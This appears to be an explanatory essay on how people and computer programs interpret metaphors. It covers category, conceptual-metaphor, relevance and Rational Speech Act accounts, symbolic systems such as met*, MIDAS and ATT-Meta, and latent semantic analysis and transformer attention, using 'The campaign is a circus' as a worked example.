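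Some experiments test how irrelevant facts affect comprehension. Students took longer to understand "My lawyer was a shark" just after reading "Sharks can swim" than after reading an unrelated sentence about tables. "Some lawyers are married" did not slow them down, although it was equally irrelevant. Glucksberg interprets this as evidence that attention to the literal shark interferes with understanding the metaphorical category. The result suggests that irrelevant facts interfere when they are about the source, but a comparison theory could explain it too, since swimming would also distract someone looking for what sharks and lawyers have in common.

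In another set of experiments, people judged whether sentences were literally true. They were slower to reject metaphors such as "Some jobs are jails" than scrambled versions such as "Some roads are jails", although both are literally false. The figurative meaning evidently came to mind even though it didn't help with the task. To check that related words alone weren't causing the delay, the researchers used metaphors that people rated as good with "some" and poor with "all". People were slower to reject "Some surgeons are butchers" but not "All surgeons are butchers", which has the same nouns. These results count against the older view that a listener tries a literal reading first and looks for another only when it fails, but they don't show that the listener reaches the figurative reading through a category.

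The theory is less able to explain how a listener finds the right category. A circus is a good example of a showy, disorderly event, but also of a travelling business and a family outing. The campaign could belong to either of the first two categories, so the target alone doesn't determine which one is meant. *Categories and Similarities* makes the more basic objection that the argument is circular. A listener can't know which category covers both an encyclopedia and a jungle until they have understood "This encyclopedia is a jungle", so they can't have used the category to understand it. The same objection applies to theories that begin with shared properties, including Ortony's. In *The Class-Inclusion Theory of Metaphor*, Cherata grants that one can construct a category containing both sides of many metaphors, but still finds the theory inadequate.

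The charge of circularity is a little too sweeping, because a procedure can discover what two things share without having the answer in advance. SME does so by trying out matches between two descriptions. Glucksberg points to a procedure that doesn't align structures, the psychologist Walter Kintsch's predication algorithm. It uses latent semantic analysis, which represents word meanings as vectors based on the texts in which the words occur. Glucksberg reports that the algorithm's interpretations closely match people's. A theory of categories still needs some such procedure, and the idea of dual reference doesn't provide one.

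### Stored mappings between domains

*Categories and Similarities* suggests that the missing help could come from metaphors people already have. If people generally think of understanding as physical movement, then a jungle, which is hard to get through, is a natural metaphor for an encyclopedia that is hard to understand.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued for such stored metaphors in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). They observed that English speakers attack positions, defend claims and shoot down arguments, and that they spend, waste, budget and invest time. They argued that these phrases are too systematic to be separate figures of speech, and that each group reflects one underlying *conceptual metaphor*. The first is that argument is war and the second is that time is money, and people use these metaphors to think and act as well as to talk. Lakoff and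 Johnson asked readers to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, with the participants as performers who try to make it balanced and pleasing. They thought people from a culture like ours probably wouldn't recognise this as arguing.

A conceptual metaphor is a mapping that stays fixed from one use to the next. For "love is a journey", Lakoff (1993), in *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, pairs travellers with lovers, the vehicle with the relationship, destinations with shared goals, and obstacles with difficulties. When one partner tells the other "We're stuck", the listener draws on what people know about stuck vehicles. The travellers can try to get the vehicle moving, stay in it and give up on arriving, or get out. The listener replaces each element with its counterpart and infers that the couple can work on the relationship, remain in it without hope of reaching their goals,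 or leave.

The stored mapping determines what carries over, because a fact about journeys can apply to love only if the elements it involves have counterparts in love. The mapping also lets listeners understand phrases they have never heard. Lakoff's example is a song lyric about driving in the fast lane on the freeway of love. "Fast lane" has no established meaning in talk about love, but fast driving is exciting and may damage the vehicle or hurt the passengers, and the mapping already connects this excitement and danger to the relationship.

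SME also replaces elements with their counterparts, but it has to find the correspondences first, whereas on Lakoff's account the listener already has them. For the circus sentence, the relevant mapping might be that politics is a show, with candidates as performers and voters as the audience. The listener would then only need to add what distinguishes circuses from other shows. This mapping is a guess. Lakoff and Johnson inferred their mappings mainly from groups of English expressions, so anyone who wants to give them to a machine must decide which groups count and how general each mapping is.

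A fixed mapping can also let too much through. In the phrase "She gave him a book", the man has the book afterwards. Speakers use the same verb for effects, as if causing something were handing it over, and the linguist Zoltán Kövecses uses two such sentences to show that the inference doesn't always survive:

- "She gave him a headache, and he still has it" makes sense.
- "She gave him a kiss, and he still has it" does not.

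In both sentences the woman corresponds to the giver, the man to the recipient, and the effect to the thing given. A headache can last, so the man can still have it later, as he could a book, but a kiss is over as soon as it happens, so he can't keep it.

Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Mark Turner explained such cases with the *invariance principle*, according to which a metaphor preserves the basic structure of the source only as far as the structure of the target allows. By structure they meant image schemas, simple patterns such as a container with an inside and an outside, or a path from one place to another. In the pattern for transfer, an object moves from one person to another and stays there. A kiss doesn't stay with the person who receives it, so that part of the pattern doesn't carry over.

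The invariance principle blocks inferences that are impossible in the target domain, but it doesn't block irrelevant ones. For example, if candidates in a campaign correspond to performers, the mapping allows the inference that a candidate has trained for years like an acrobat. The principle doesn't block this inference because nothing about campaigns makes it impossible.

### Relevance to the conversation

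The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson would rule out the trained candidates by considering what the speaker is trying to tell the listener. Their relevance theory treats metaphor as ordinary communication, in which listeners assume that what a speaker says is worth the effort of interpreting. Relevance increases with the number of useful conclusions an interpretation offers and decreases with the effort needed to reach it. The listener therefore starts with the interpretations that come most easily and stops at one that is relevant enough.

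According to relevance theory, understanding a metaphor requires no special procedure. When someone says that a town is an hour away and it is really 55 minutes, the listener adjusts the meaning of "an hour" without noticing. On this account, the listener adjusts "circus" in the same way. *Formalizing the Pragmatics of Metaphor Understanding* (Kao, Bergen and Goodman, 2014) gives the example "My lawyer is a shark". The listener looks for features of sharks that would matter in a conversation about a lawyer, and so chooses viciousness rather than fins.

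The theory is most convincing when the same source conveys different things on different occasions. The tent is usually irrelevant to a political circus, but it mattered in the CNN report on Ukraine. A fixed category of showy, disorderly events would not include the tent, but a listener who expects every part of the sentence to be relevant will work out what the tent contributes.

It is much less clear how a program could apply the theory. The programmer would need to measure useful conclusions and effort, and to decide how much relevance is enough. Kao and colleagues, who consider their approach close to relevance theory, replaced these with quantities a program can calculate.

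### A speaker and a listener who reason about each other

Kao and colleagues extended the Rational Speech Act model, a mathematical model of conversation in which speaker and listener each consider how the other would reason. Their example is "John is a shark". In the model, John's category, c, is either shark or person. He also has a list of features, f, such as being scary, each of which is present or absent. The speaker's utterance, u, names one of the two categories.

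**The literal listener** believes whatever the speaker says. On hearing "shark", this listener concludes that John is a fish and has the features that sharks usually have:

L₀(c, f | u) = P(f | c) if c = u, and 0 otherwise

**The speaker** has a goal, g, which is to convey one particular feature. The speaker judges an utterance by how likely it would make the literal listener to believe the truth about that feature, and ignores any false beliefs about the others:

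U(u | g, f) = log Σ L₀(c, f′ | u), adding up all c and all f′ for which g(f′) = g(f)

S₁(u | g, f) ∝ exp[λ · U(u | g, f)]

The symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1, and λ controls how reliably the speaker chooses the better utterance. This step makes metaphor possible. If the speaker only wants to convey that John is scary, it doesn't matter that "shark" would also convince a literal listener that he has fins.

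**The pragmatic listener** works backwards from the utterance to what the speaker probably meant, without knowing the speaker's goal for certain:

L₁(c, f | u) ∝ P(c) · P(f | c) · Σ P(g) · S₁(u | g, f), adding up all goals g

P(c) is the prior probability that John belongs to each category, shark or person, and P(g) is the prior probability that the speaker has each goal. Because the pragmatic listener is almost sure that John is a person, the best explanation for the utterance is that he is scary and the speaker wanted to say so.

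### The circus sentence under two topics

The following calculation applies these equations to the campaign, with invented numbers. A circus has an 80% chance of being chaotic and an 80% chance of being entertaining, while a campaign has a 20% chance of each. The two features are independent within each category. The speaker can say either "It's a circus" or "It's a campaign", and λ is 3.

Suppose someone has asked, "Is the campaign well run?" The pragmatic listener now thinks there is a 90% chance that the speaker's goal is to convey how chaotic the campaign is, and a 10% chance that it is to convey how entertaining it is.

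Suppose a speaker wants to convey whether the campaign is chaotic, and it is. "Circus" would make a literal listener 80% sure that it is chaotic, and "campaign" only 20% sure. Because λ is 3, the speaker compares the cubes of these numbers, 0.512 and 0.008. The probability of saying "circus" is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 0.985. If the campaign were not chaotic, the probability would be only 0.015. The figures for entertainment are the same.

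The listener then considers the four kinds of campaign the speaker might be describing. For a campaign that is chaotic but not entertaining, the chance of hearing "circus" is 0.9 × 0.985 + 0.1 × 0.015, or 0.888.

| Kind of campaign | Probability beforehand | Chance that the speaker says "circus" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic and entertaining | 0.04 | 0.985 | 0.039 |
| Chaotic only | 0.16 | 0.888 | 0.142 |
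| Entertaining only | 0.16 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

The products add up to 0.209, and the two chaotic kinds account for 0.181 of that. The listener is therefore 87% sure that the campaign is chaotic. The same calculation for the two entertaining kinds gives 27%.

If the question had been "Is the campaign fun to watch?", the 90% and the 10% would change places, and so would the results:

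| What the listener knows | Chaotic | Entertaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| "It's a circus", after an open question | 57% | 57% |
| "It's a circus", after "Is the campaign well run?" | 87% | 27% |
| "It's a circus", after "Is the campaign fun to watch?" | 27% | 87% |

These percentages assume that the thing under discussion is a campaign. If the listener starts with a 1% probability that it is literally a circus, that probability rises to only about 4% after either question.

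The word and the listener's knowledge of circuses stay the same, so only the topic can explain the change. This fits how people use the metaphor, which conveys chaos in a complaint about a government's crises but can advertise a good show as the title of a television series. The model also avoids inferring that the campaign has elephants. If no plausible goal involves elephants, their presence doesn't affect what the speaker says, so the listener still thinks the campaign probably has none.

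### How well the model predicts people's interpretations

Kao and colleagues tested the model on 32 metaphors that compared a man to an animal. They asked 100 people for the adjective that each animal brought to mind and kept the three most popular for each animal, leaving out colours and synonyms. For sharks these were scary, dangerous and mean. Another 60 people judged how likely each combination of features was in the animal and in a man, which provided the model's P(f | c). Then 49 people read short conversations in which someone asked either "What is he like?" or a specific question such as "Is he scary?", and got either a literal answer or "He is a shark". These readers rated how likely the man was to have each of the three features.

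The metaphor raised people's confidence in all three features. A literal answer such as "He is scary" raised confidence in the feature it named more than the metaphor did, but had no measurable effect on the other two. People who heard the metaphor rated the first feature higher when the question was specifically about it than when the question was open, but the specific question made no significant difference to the other two. In the circus example, by contrast, a question about chaos sharply lowers the estimate for entertainment. The drop is this large partly because the example uses a 90% probability for the goal, whereas Kao and colleagues' best fit was 60%. Their experiment supports the claim that a topic can raise the estimate for one feature, but does not show that it lowers the estimates for others.

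Across 192 ratings (32 metaphors, three features and two kinds of question), the correlation between the model's predictions and people's average ratings was 0.6, rising to 0.7 for the most popular feature of each animal. A simpler statistical model, which combined the same feature probabilities and the type of question without any reasoning about the speaker, reached 0.45, so the reasoning improves the predictions. Kao and colleagues describe the fit as close, which seems generous, since a correlation of 0.6 accounts for 36% of the variation in the ratings. People's ratings had a reliability of 0.83, which leaves room for a better model. Kao and colleagues also fitted λ, the goal probability and the category probability to these same ratings.

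The model's largest error was for "He is an ant". People associate ants with being small, strong and busy. The model predicted that the man was probably strong, but people thought this less likely. Kao and colleagues suspected that listeners also consider what else the speaker could have said, and that a speaker who wanted to convey strength would have chosen "He is an ox". When they added this alternative, the model's estimate for strength fell. They couldn't do the same for all 32 metaphors because each animal had its own set of features. The same reasoning probably applies to calling the campaign a circus, since someone who only wanted to say that it draws crowds could have called it a festival.

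Some of the selection took place before the model ran. Sharks have fins, but "finned" was not among the three popular adjectives, so the model never had to rule it out. Other lists did include features that a man could hardly share, such as "scaly" for fish and "quacking" for ducks. All the features were single adjectives, and the model cannot represent one event causing another, the kind of relation that structure mapping handles best. When Kao and colleagues let the simulated speaker and listener reason about each other for more rounds, the model no longer reliably produced metaphorical interpretations, and the researchers did not yet know why.

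Someone who wanted to build a machine on any of these accounts would have to supply it with quite different knowledge:

| Account | What carries over | What does the selecting | What a machine would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience imbalance | Shared features that are prominent in the source but not in the target | The difference in salience | The features of both concepts and how salient each one is in each concept |
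| Category inclusion | The properties of a broader category that the source exemplifies | The choice of category | Which categories a circus exemplifies, and which of them suits the campaign |
| Conceptual metaphor | Whatever has a counterpart in a stored mapping | The mapping, within the limits that the target's structure sets | A stock of mappings, and enough about the target to tell which inferences it rules out |
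| Relevance theory | Whatever makes the utterance worth the listener's effort | The expectation that the speaker is being relevant | The context, the listener's beliefs, and a measure of effort and benefit |
| Kao and colleagues' model | The features that best explain why the speaker chose the word | Inference about the speaker's goal | How likely each feature is in both concepts, what the speaker may want to convey, and what else the speaker could have said |

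## Symbolic programs written to interpret metaphor

Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that interpret metaphors using knowledge that people wrote as explicit statements and rules. Its main attraction is that a programmer can trace each conclusion to the statements and rules behind it, and correct them if the conclusion is wrong. In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) add a scientific reason. They say that a program that merely reproduces people's answers is like an aeroplane, which flies but does little to explain how birds fly. A program that follows the steps of a psychological theory can be used to test that theory, because its mistakes may reveal steps that the theory describes badly or leaves out.

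### Violated preferences

Yorick Wilks's *preference semantics*, from the 1970s, checks whether words appear with the kinds of words they usually accompany. The entry for "drink" includes a preference for an animal as the drinker. "My car drinks gasoline" violates this preference, so the sentence must be either metaphorical or nonsensical. A second procedure compares the sentence with a list of simple facts about cars. The closest match is that the engine uses a liquid, so the procedure replaces "drink" with "use" and concludes that the car uses gasoline. This is true but uninformative, since a speaker who chooses "drinks" usually means that the car uses a lot. Fass reports in *met* (1991) that Wilks built the preference check into a machine translation system.

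Fass's own method, met* (pronounced "met star"), also covers metonymy, in which a speaker refers to one thing by naming something related to it. A waiter who says "The ham sandwich is waiting for his check" means the customer who ordered it. Metonymies violate preferences too, so a violation alone can't identify a metaphor. Fass's program, meta5, therefore applies a series of tests:

| Test | Example that passes | Classification |
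|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence satisfy the verb's preference? | "The man drank beer" | Literal |
| If not, does a stock relationship, such as container for contents, explain the violation? | "Denise drank the bottle" | Metonymy |
| If not, is there a relevant analogy with the kind of thing the verb prefers? | "The car drank gasoline" | Metaphor |
| If not, no test remains | "The idea drank the heart" | Anomaly |

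The third test selects what carries over, based on the verb. Because the verb is "drank", the program searches for something cars do that corresponds to an animal's drinking, and finds that cars and animals both use up a liquid. It never checks the animal's fur or legs. This works well when the verb is informative, but "is" in "The campaign is a circus" gives almost no indication of which facts about circuses matter.

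Trying the literal reading first conflicts with evidence that people notice figurative meanings even when they are only judging literal truth. Fass replied to this kind of criticism that a program could run all the tests in parallel. He believed meta5 was the first program to recognise both metaphor and metonymy, though he claimed success only on selected examples in short English sentences.

Fass also acknowledged that many metaphors violate no preference. "Idi Amin is an animal", said of the Ugandan dictator, is literally true because human beings are animals. "People are not cattle" is also literally true. "The rock is becoming brittle with age" could describe a stone or an elderly professor. Keir Starmer's complaint that "the circus moves on" violates no preference either, since real circuses move on. A program that looks for a metaphor only when a preference is violated would take all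 of these sentences literally.

Often only the situation shows that a sentence is metaphorical. In an example that Fass takes from the philosopher Mark Johnson, a professor tells a biology class that all men are animals, and a student says the same thing to her roommate after a date. Fass largely agreed with Andrew Ortony that a metaphor is an expression whose literal reading doesn't fit its context. But the preferences in met* cover only the other words in the same sentence, which are a small part of the context, so the method can't distinguish the professor's remark from the student's.

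### What is unusual about the source

Patrick Winston studied how a computer could learn from a teacher's hints. In *Learning by Creating and Justifying Transfer Frames* (Winston, 1977), the teacher tells a program that Robbie, a robot, is like a fox, and the program has to work out that Robbie is clever. Most people would ask "In what way?", but Winston didn't let the program ask because he wanted to study how it could find the answer alone.

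The program stores each concept as a frame, which is a list of slots with values. The frame for a fox gives its kind as small mammal, its colour as red and its cleverness as VERY-HIGH. From this the program creates a *transfer frame*, a filter that determines which slots may pass from the source to the target. It starts with how foxes differ from other small forest mammals, not with what foxes and Robbie have in common, and then checks the result against its information about other robots.

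The program first collects the source's slots with extreme values, VERY-HIGH or VERY-LOW. If these provide nothing new about the target, it tries slots marked in its knowledge base as generally important. After that it tries slots that the source's close relatives lack, and then slots where the relatives have different values. If none of these methods works, it uses all the source's slots. It then narrows the candidates by preferring slots that a typical example of the target's kind would have, or that some close relative of the target has. For the fox, the first method finds cleverness, so the red colour doesn't carry over.

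Winston tested these procedures on a small world of blocks, balls and boxes. When the teacher said that an unknown box was like a certain pyramid, the program inferred that the box was very tall, because height was the pyramid's only extreme value. When the teacher compared the unknown object to a box used for storage, the program inferred that it was also for storage, because the knowledge base marked purpose as important. The program also stored notes on what it learned so that it could justify later conclusions.

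The program could learn facts about the target that it didn't already have, which a rule restricted to shared features cannot do. Winston had it reject any transfer into a slot that already contained a value, so it could not use a metaphor to revise a fact it already had.

If someone had marked the disorder of a circus as VERY-HIGH, this method would carry disorder over to the campaign. But circus performers are also unusually skilled for entertainers, so skill could be marked VERY-HIGH too. It would then pass the same test, and probably the later filters, since campaigns can also be more or less skilful. The program measures what is unusual about circuses, which isn't always what the speaker wants to say about the campaign.

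### Stored metaphors and simulated movement

James Martin's MIDAS, from the late 1980s, started with metaphors that people already use. It was part of the Unix Consultant, a system developed at Berkeley to advise beginners on the Unix operating system. A beginner might ask "How can I kill a process?", meaning how to stop a running program. MIDAS stored conventional metaphors in its lexicon, including the connection between killing a living thing and terminating a process, so it could interpret the question directly, without first trying the literal meaning and finding a violation.

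When no stored metaphor fitted, MIDAS tried to extend an existing one. For example, a system that understands "killing" a process can start from that metaphor to interpret "my process died". Martin's *Understanding New Metaphors* (1987) reported that the language of Unix showed all the regularities he had predicted and that a program could use them to understand new senses. He also worked with metaphors about diseases and ideas. His *Conventional Metaphor and the Lexicon* argues that neither a narrow theory of word meanings nor general world knowledge is enough for non-literal language, which is why MIDAS combined a lexicon with a way to extend it.

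MIDAS can look up the meaning of a conventional metaphor such as "circus" because whoever wrote the lexicon already selected what carries over. It can also extend a stored metaphor to interpret a related new phrase, but extension helps much less with a source and target that nobody has connected before.

Srini Narayanan's program KARMA, from the late 1990s, interpreted short stories about politics and economics by simulating physical actions. Suppose a headline says that a government has stumbled on the road to reform. In a simulation of walking, stumbling interrupts the walker's progress, and the walker then regains balance or falls. The program would use stored mappings from movement to policy to infer from these results that the reform has run into trouble and may fail. The walker's shoes don't carry over because no mapping applies to them. This method can produce detailed inferences from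 a single verb, but it needs a model of the action and a mapping for its results.

Narayanan explains in *Moving Right Along* that KARMA received newspaper stories whose grammar had already been analysed, rather than ordinary text. A critical blog post, *Srinivas Sankara Narayanan* (2011), counts nine snippets, totalling 116 words, in the test set of Narayanan's dissertation. The blogger thought the set had been specially constructed, whereas Narayanan describes the stories as coming from newspapers. Both could be true if he adapted them. Either way, nine snippets can show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would work on other stories.

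### Reasoning inside a pretence

ATT-Meta, which John Barnden and his colleagues developed at the University of Birmingham, temporarily treats a metaphor as literally true. It uses ordinary knowledge about the source to draw conclusions from this pretence, then carries over only those that its rules can translate into statements about the target. Barnden (2016), in *Mixed metaphor*, compares this to imagining what would have happened if Barack Obama had lost the 2012 election, which a person can do in detail without believing that he lost.

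One of Barnden's examples is "One part of Mary was insisting that Mike was adorable." Taken literally, Mary contains a small person who insists on something. People usually insist because somebody disagrees, so there is probably a second small person inside Mary who denies that Mike is adorable. ATT-Meta then applies two correspondence rules:

- If at least one inner person has a reason to believe something, the real person has a reason to believe it.
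- The real person actually believes something only if all the inner persons believe it.

The program infers that Mary has reasons to think Mike is adorable and reasons to think he isn't, and that she hasn't settled on either belief. The small people and their insisting help to build the imagined scene, but nothing in the real Mary has to correspond to them, and the program doesn't carry them over to her. It can therefore use a rich scene with very few rules. ATT-Meta also has only two correspondence rules for viewing the mind as a physical space. *Metaphorical reasoning with an economical set of mappings*, by members of the group, defends this economy.

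Some kinds of information carry over regardless of what the metaphor is about. Barnden calls the rules that transfer them *view-neutral mapping adjuncts*. If the sentence mentions "one small voice" inside Mary, the voice is quiet, and so relatively unimportant, in the pretence. An adjunct carries over this lack of importance, so Mary's reason for thinking Mike adorable must be weak. In *Domain-transcending mappings in a system for metaphorical reasoning*, Barnden, Glasbey and colleagues also include the way an event unfolds, its speed, and people's mental and emotional states. Fischer's *Two analogy strategies* (2018) describes further adjuncts for negation, ability, cause, manner, extent and duration.

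Some metaphors rely almost entirely on adjuncts. "The thought is a dark cloud hanging over her" describes a girl thinking about her stepmother's arrival. A dark cloud is depressing and may stay for some time, so the program infers that the thought depresses her and that her mood will probably last. It can infer this without finding anything in her mind that corresponds to water vapour.

ATT-Meta can also handle cases in which an ordinary inference about the source fails in the target. If Mary gives John a book, she no longer has it, but if she gives him a cold, she may well still have hers. For metaphors that treat diseases as possessions, Barnden therefore adds the assumption that the possession can be copied, like a document. This assumption is only a default, and "offloaded" overrides it in "John offloaded his cold onto Mary", which implies that John no longer has the cold.

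The program doesn't accept English sentences or recognise which ones are metaphorical, so someone has to convert each sentence into logical statements and set up the pretence. Barnden designed the approach mainly for metaphors that extend a familiar view, such as the mind as a space, rather than for completely unfamiliar combinations. His chapter supports it with detailed analyses of individual sentences, many from magazines, novels and broadcasts. These show that a small set of rules can produce subtle interpretations, but Barnden chose both the rules and the sentences.

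### The circus as a pretence

The same method can be applied to the circus sentence. The steps below are a worked example, not output from ATT-Meta. They use a correspondence from Fischer's work in which looking at something stands for thinking about it.

1. In the pretence, the campaign is literally a circus. By default, the voters are its crowd, and the candidates' speeches, stunts and policy announcements are its acts.
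2. Several acts take place at once in a circus, so the crowd can't look at any one act for long.
3. The correspondence rule connects the crowd's looking at an act to the voters' thinking about it. Like Barnden's own rules, this one has a condition attached: the thing in question must also exist outside the pretence.
4. Adjuncts carry over the negation, the ability and the duration.
5. Outside the pretence, the program concludes that voters can't think about any one speech or announcement for long.

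Given suitable descriptions, SME would draw a similar inference, that the candidates' stunts distract the voters. But SME needs a description of the campaign with relations that match those of the circus, whereas ATT-Meta needs only a general rule about looking and thinking, which would apply equally well to "I took another look at the budget".

The condition in step 3 prevents one kind of over-transfer. Without it, the program could infer from the crowd looking at elephants that the voters think about elephants. The real campaign has no elephants, so the rule doesn't apply to them. The stripes on the tent also stay in the pretence unless some rule exports them.

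The adjuncts are a less reliable safeguard. A circus crowd normally watches with delight, and emotional attitudes carry over by default. The program could therefore infer that voters regard the campaign with delight, which would reverse the meaning of a complaint. All exported conclusions are provisional, so information that the voters are fed up would cancel this one, but the program needs a source for that information.

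One of Barnden's examples shows how much the interpretation of a metaphor can depend on the conversation. A politician told the BBC that he didn't think a Chinese investment in mining came with strings attached, and added that any strings must be made of nylon. Because nylon is translucent, Barnden takes this to mean that any conditions would be hard to notice. Some people who read the sentence out of context thought it meant the conditions were strong. A pretence about nylon strings supports both conclusions, and the correspondence between strings and conditions doesn't favour either.

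### Mapping as much as possible, or as little as necessary

Fischer distinguishes programs that try to find as many correspondences as possible from those that try to use only a few. SME, which keeps adding compatible matches, is in the first group. ATT-Meta, in the second, starts from a few familiar correspondences, extends them with adjuncts, and adds others only when the sentence would otherwise make no sense. Fischer identifies just two other detailed computational models of this restrictive kind, Narayanan's and Jerry Hobbs's. Hobbs used the term "selective inferencing" for the controlled choice of which inferences to draw.

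In standard models of analogical inference, a reasoner can copy something from the source into a conclusion about the target even when the target has no known counterpart for it. This is useful for discovery, since the missing counterpart may turn out to exist. ATT-Meta doesn't permit such copying. In the sentence about Mary, for example, it would be a mistake to look for the part of her brain that does the insisting.

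Fischer proposes that people normally use the first approach to solve problems and the second to interpret metaphors. He thinks that confusing them has misled philosophers. When English speakers say that they see a point or look at an issue, the listener only needs to understand that somebody knows or thinks about something. A philosopher who extends the comparison as far as it will go may end up imagining an inner space in which the mind looks at its own contents. Fischer argues that influential ideas about introspection arose in this way.

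His evidence is mainly careful reconstructions of how people could reach each interpretation, which support the proposal less directly than an experiment would. He does make a good case that an inference useful in science can be wrong in conversation. A restrictive program still needs a suitable correspondence before it can start. The circus sentence is fairly easy because looking and thinking are a familiar pair. For a comparison nobody has made before, SME could still search two descriptions for a common structure, but ATT-Meta might have little to work with except its adjuncts.

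### METCL and compatible properties

METCL, a 2025 system by Antonio Lieto and colleagues, generates metaphors by combining concepts rather than mapping relations. It follows the theory that a metaphor places its target in a category named by the source. One concept, the HEAD, supplies the basic category, and the other, the MODIFIER, contributes only the typical properties compatible with the HEAD. In a metaphor that calls a campaign a circus, the campaign would be the HEAD and the circus the MODIFIER.

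*A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination* (2018) presents Lieto and Pozzato's underlying logic, with a stone lion as an example. Each typical property has a number for how strongly the system expects it, such as 0.9 for stones being hard, 0.8 for their being greyish and 0.7 for their rolling. A lion is typically alive and has fur and a tail. The logic selects from different combinations of the two concepts' properties, and in the one it selects, the stone lion inherits only its shape from the lion. It doesn't have to represent how a lion's parts are related.

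Compatibility is a weaker test than relevance. Bipin Indurkhya's 1988 formal theory of metaphor has a similar limitation. As Fass describes it, a metaphor is coherent in this theory if the statements it carries over are consistent with what the system holds about the target. Highly trained candidates are consistent with a campaign, so neither test would exclude them. METCL takes its properties from ConceptNet, so it could also give the campaign the circus's helium balloon. *Enhancing multimodal analogical reasoning with Logic Augmented Generation* (2025) criticises METCL because it may import properties unrelated to the conversation. METCL also relies on MetaNet, a catalogue of metaphors and the situations they draw on. If MetaNet has no suitable entry, METCL must first add a provisional one.

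Donvito and Lieto compared METCL with SME on six requirements drawn from two theories. SME met the four from structure mapping, which are one-to-one correspondence, parallel connectivity, systematicity and the projection of new inferences. METCL met the two from the category theory, which are forming a category and selecting properties. With the requirements weighted by importance, SME scored 0.6 out of 1 and METCL 0.4. In the text, Donvito and Lieto also credit METCL with projecting new inferences, citing people's favourable ratings of the properties it generated, but they leave this out of the score. Including it would raise METCL to 0.5. The scores measure how closely each program follows the theories, so a program could score well and still interpret the circus sentence poorly.

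## The case that language models have learned to select the right features

Fass, Winston and Barnden had to write down facts or rules for their programs. Kintsch's predication algorithm was an early way for a program to get its knowledge from ordinary text instead. Glucksberg had relied on intuition to choose the category of predatory creatures for "My lawyer is a shark", so Kintsch (2000), in *Metaphor comprehension*, wanted a procedure that would find the relevant features automatically.

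The algorithm relies on latent semantic analysis, which computed a vector of 300 numbers for each word from about 37,000 documents. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when the words are unrelated. "Shark" has a cosine of 0.74 with "fins" and −0.01 with "lawyer". Averaging the vectors for "lawyer" and "shark" gives a point somewhere between the two that represents neither, and "My shark is a lawyer" would have exactly the same average. Kintsch's algorithm selects some other words before it averages:

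1. Find the source's nearest neighbours, which are the words with the highest cosines. Kintsch found that metaphors need at least 500.
2. Of these, keep the few that are closest to the target (Kintsch used five), and discard any whose cosine with the target is below 0.14.
3. Average the vectors for the target, the source and the words that are left.

This example applies these steps to "The campaign is a circus", using invented vectors of three numbers. The numbers roughly represent how much a word has to do with circus acts, commotion and politics. "Circus" is (4, 3, 0), "campaign" is (0, 3, 4) and "spectacle" is (3, 4, 0). Every vector has a length of 5, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by 25. For "spectacle" and "campaign", this is (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / 25, or 0.48.

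| Word | Vector | Cosine with "circus" | Cosine with "campaign" | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spectacle | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 | Yes |
| elephant | (5, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 | No, unrelated to the target |
| chaos | (0, 5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| ballot | (0, 0, 5) | 0.00 | 0.80 | No, unrelated to the source |

The average of "campaign", "circus", "spectacle" and "chaos" is (1.75, 3.75, 1). Its cosine with "chaos" is 0.88, compared with 0.60 for "campaign" alone. Its cosine with "elephant" is still 0.41 because the average includes "circus". Averaging only "campaign" and "circus" gives 0.73 for "chaos" and 0.49 for "elephant". Kintsch's real vectors showed a similar pattern. The vector for "My lawyer is a shark" moved strongly towards "viciousness" and slightly towards fish-related meanings.

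The algorithm is less successful at excluding features that are plausible but irrelevant. If "training" had the vector (3, 0, 4), its cosine would be 0.48 with "circus" and 0.64 with "campaign". It would pass both tests and be closer to "campaign" than either "spectacle" or "chaos" is. Even "elephant" might pass if the documents were American political journalism, since the elephant is the symbol of the Republican Party.

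Kintsch tried seven more metaphors from an earlier psychology experiment, comparing each result with one relevant word and one irrelevant one. Six came out closer to the relevant word. The average cosines were 0.36 for relevant words and 0.22 for irrelevant ones, whereas plain averaging gave 0.32 and 0.30. The exception was "Her marriage is an icebox", which scored 0.03 for both "cold" and "refrigerator". The documents contained little about iceboxes and didn't connect marriage with cold. Kintsch concluded that a metaphor can only emphasise a feature that the target already has, at least weakly. Ortony's account has the same difficulty with new information. The vectors also don't record how words are related, so a campaign whose vector is close to "chaos" might be causing it, suffering from it or ending it.

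### How a language model adjusts a word to its context

In latent semantic analysis, "circus" has the same vector in every sentence until a separate algorithm modifies it. A language model also starts with a fixed vector for each token, but it recalculates that vector at every layer. Most current language models are transformers, networks that use a calculation called *attention* to update each token's vector with information from other tokens.

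For each token, the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what kind of information the token needs, the key what kind it can offer to others, and the value the information itself. The model multiplies the query of one token, i, by the key of another, j, to get a score, and then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

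Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the sum covers every token available to i. The model then multiplies each of those tokens' values by its weight, adds the results, and uses the total to update the vector for i. Suppose that the scaled scores for "circus" are 2 with "campaign" and 1 with itself, and far lower with the other words. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the information comes from "campaign". A large model does many such calculations in parallel in each layer, then processes each token's vector separately.

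In models such as GPT and Llama, the vector for a token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The vectors for "circus" and the full stop can therefore take in information about "campaign", and the full stop can also draw on "circus", but the vector for "campaign" isn't affected by the words after it. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that fills in missing words, can use context in both directions.

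Kintsch wrote the rule that selects words close to both source and target, but nobody writes such a rule for a transformer. Training adjusts the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values to make the model better at predicting text. After "The campaign is a circus", a writer is more likely to mention confusion than elephants, so a model that carries over the right features will predict the next words more accurately. Training therefore favors selecting the right features, but only tests can show whether a model has learned to do so.

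### Choosing between two paraphrases

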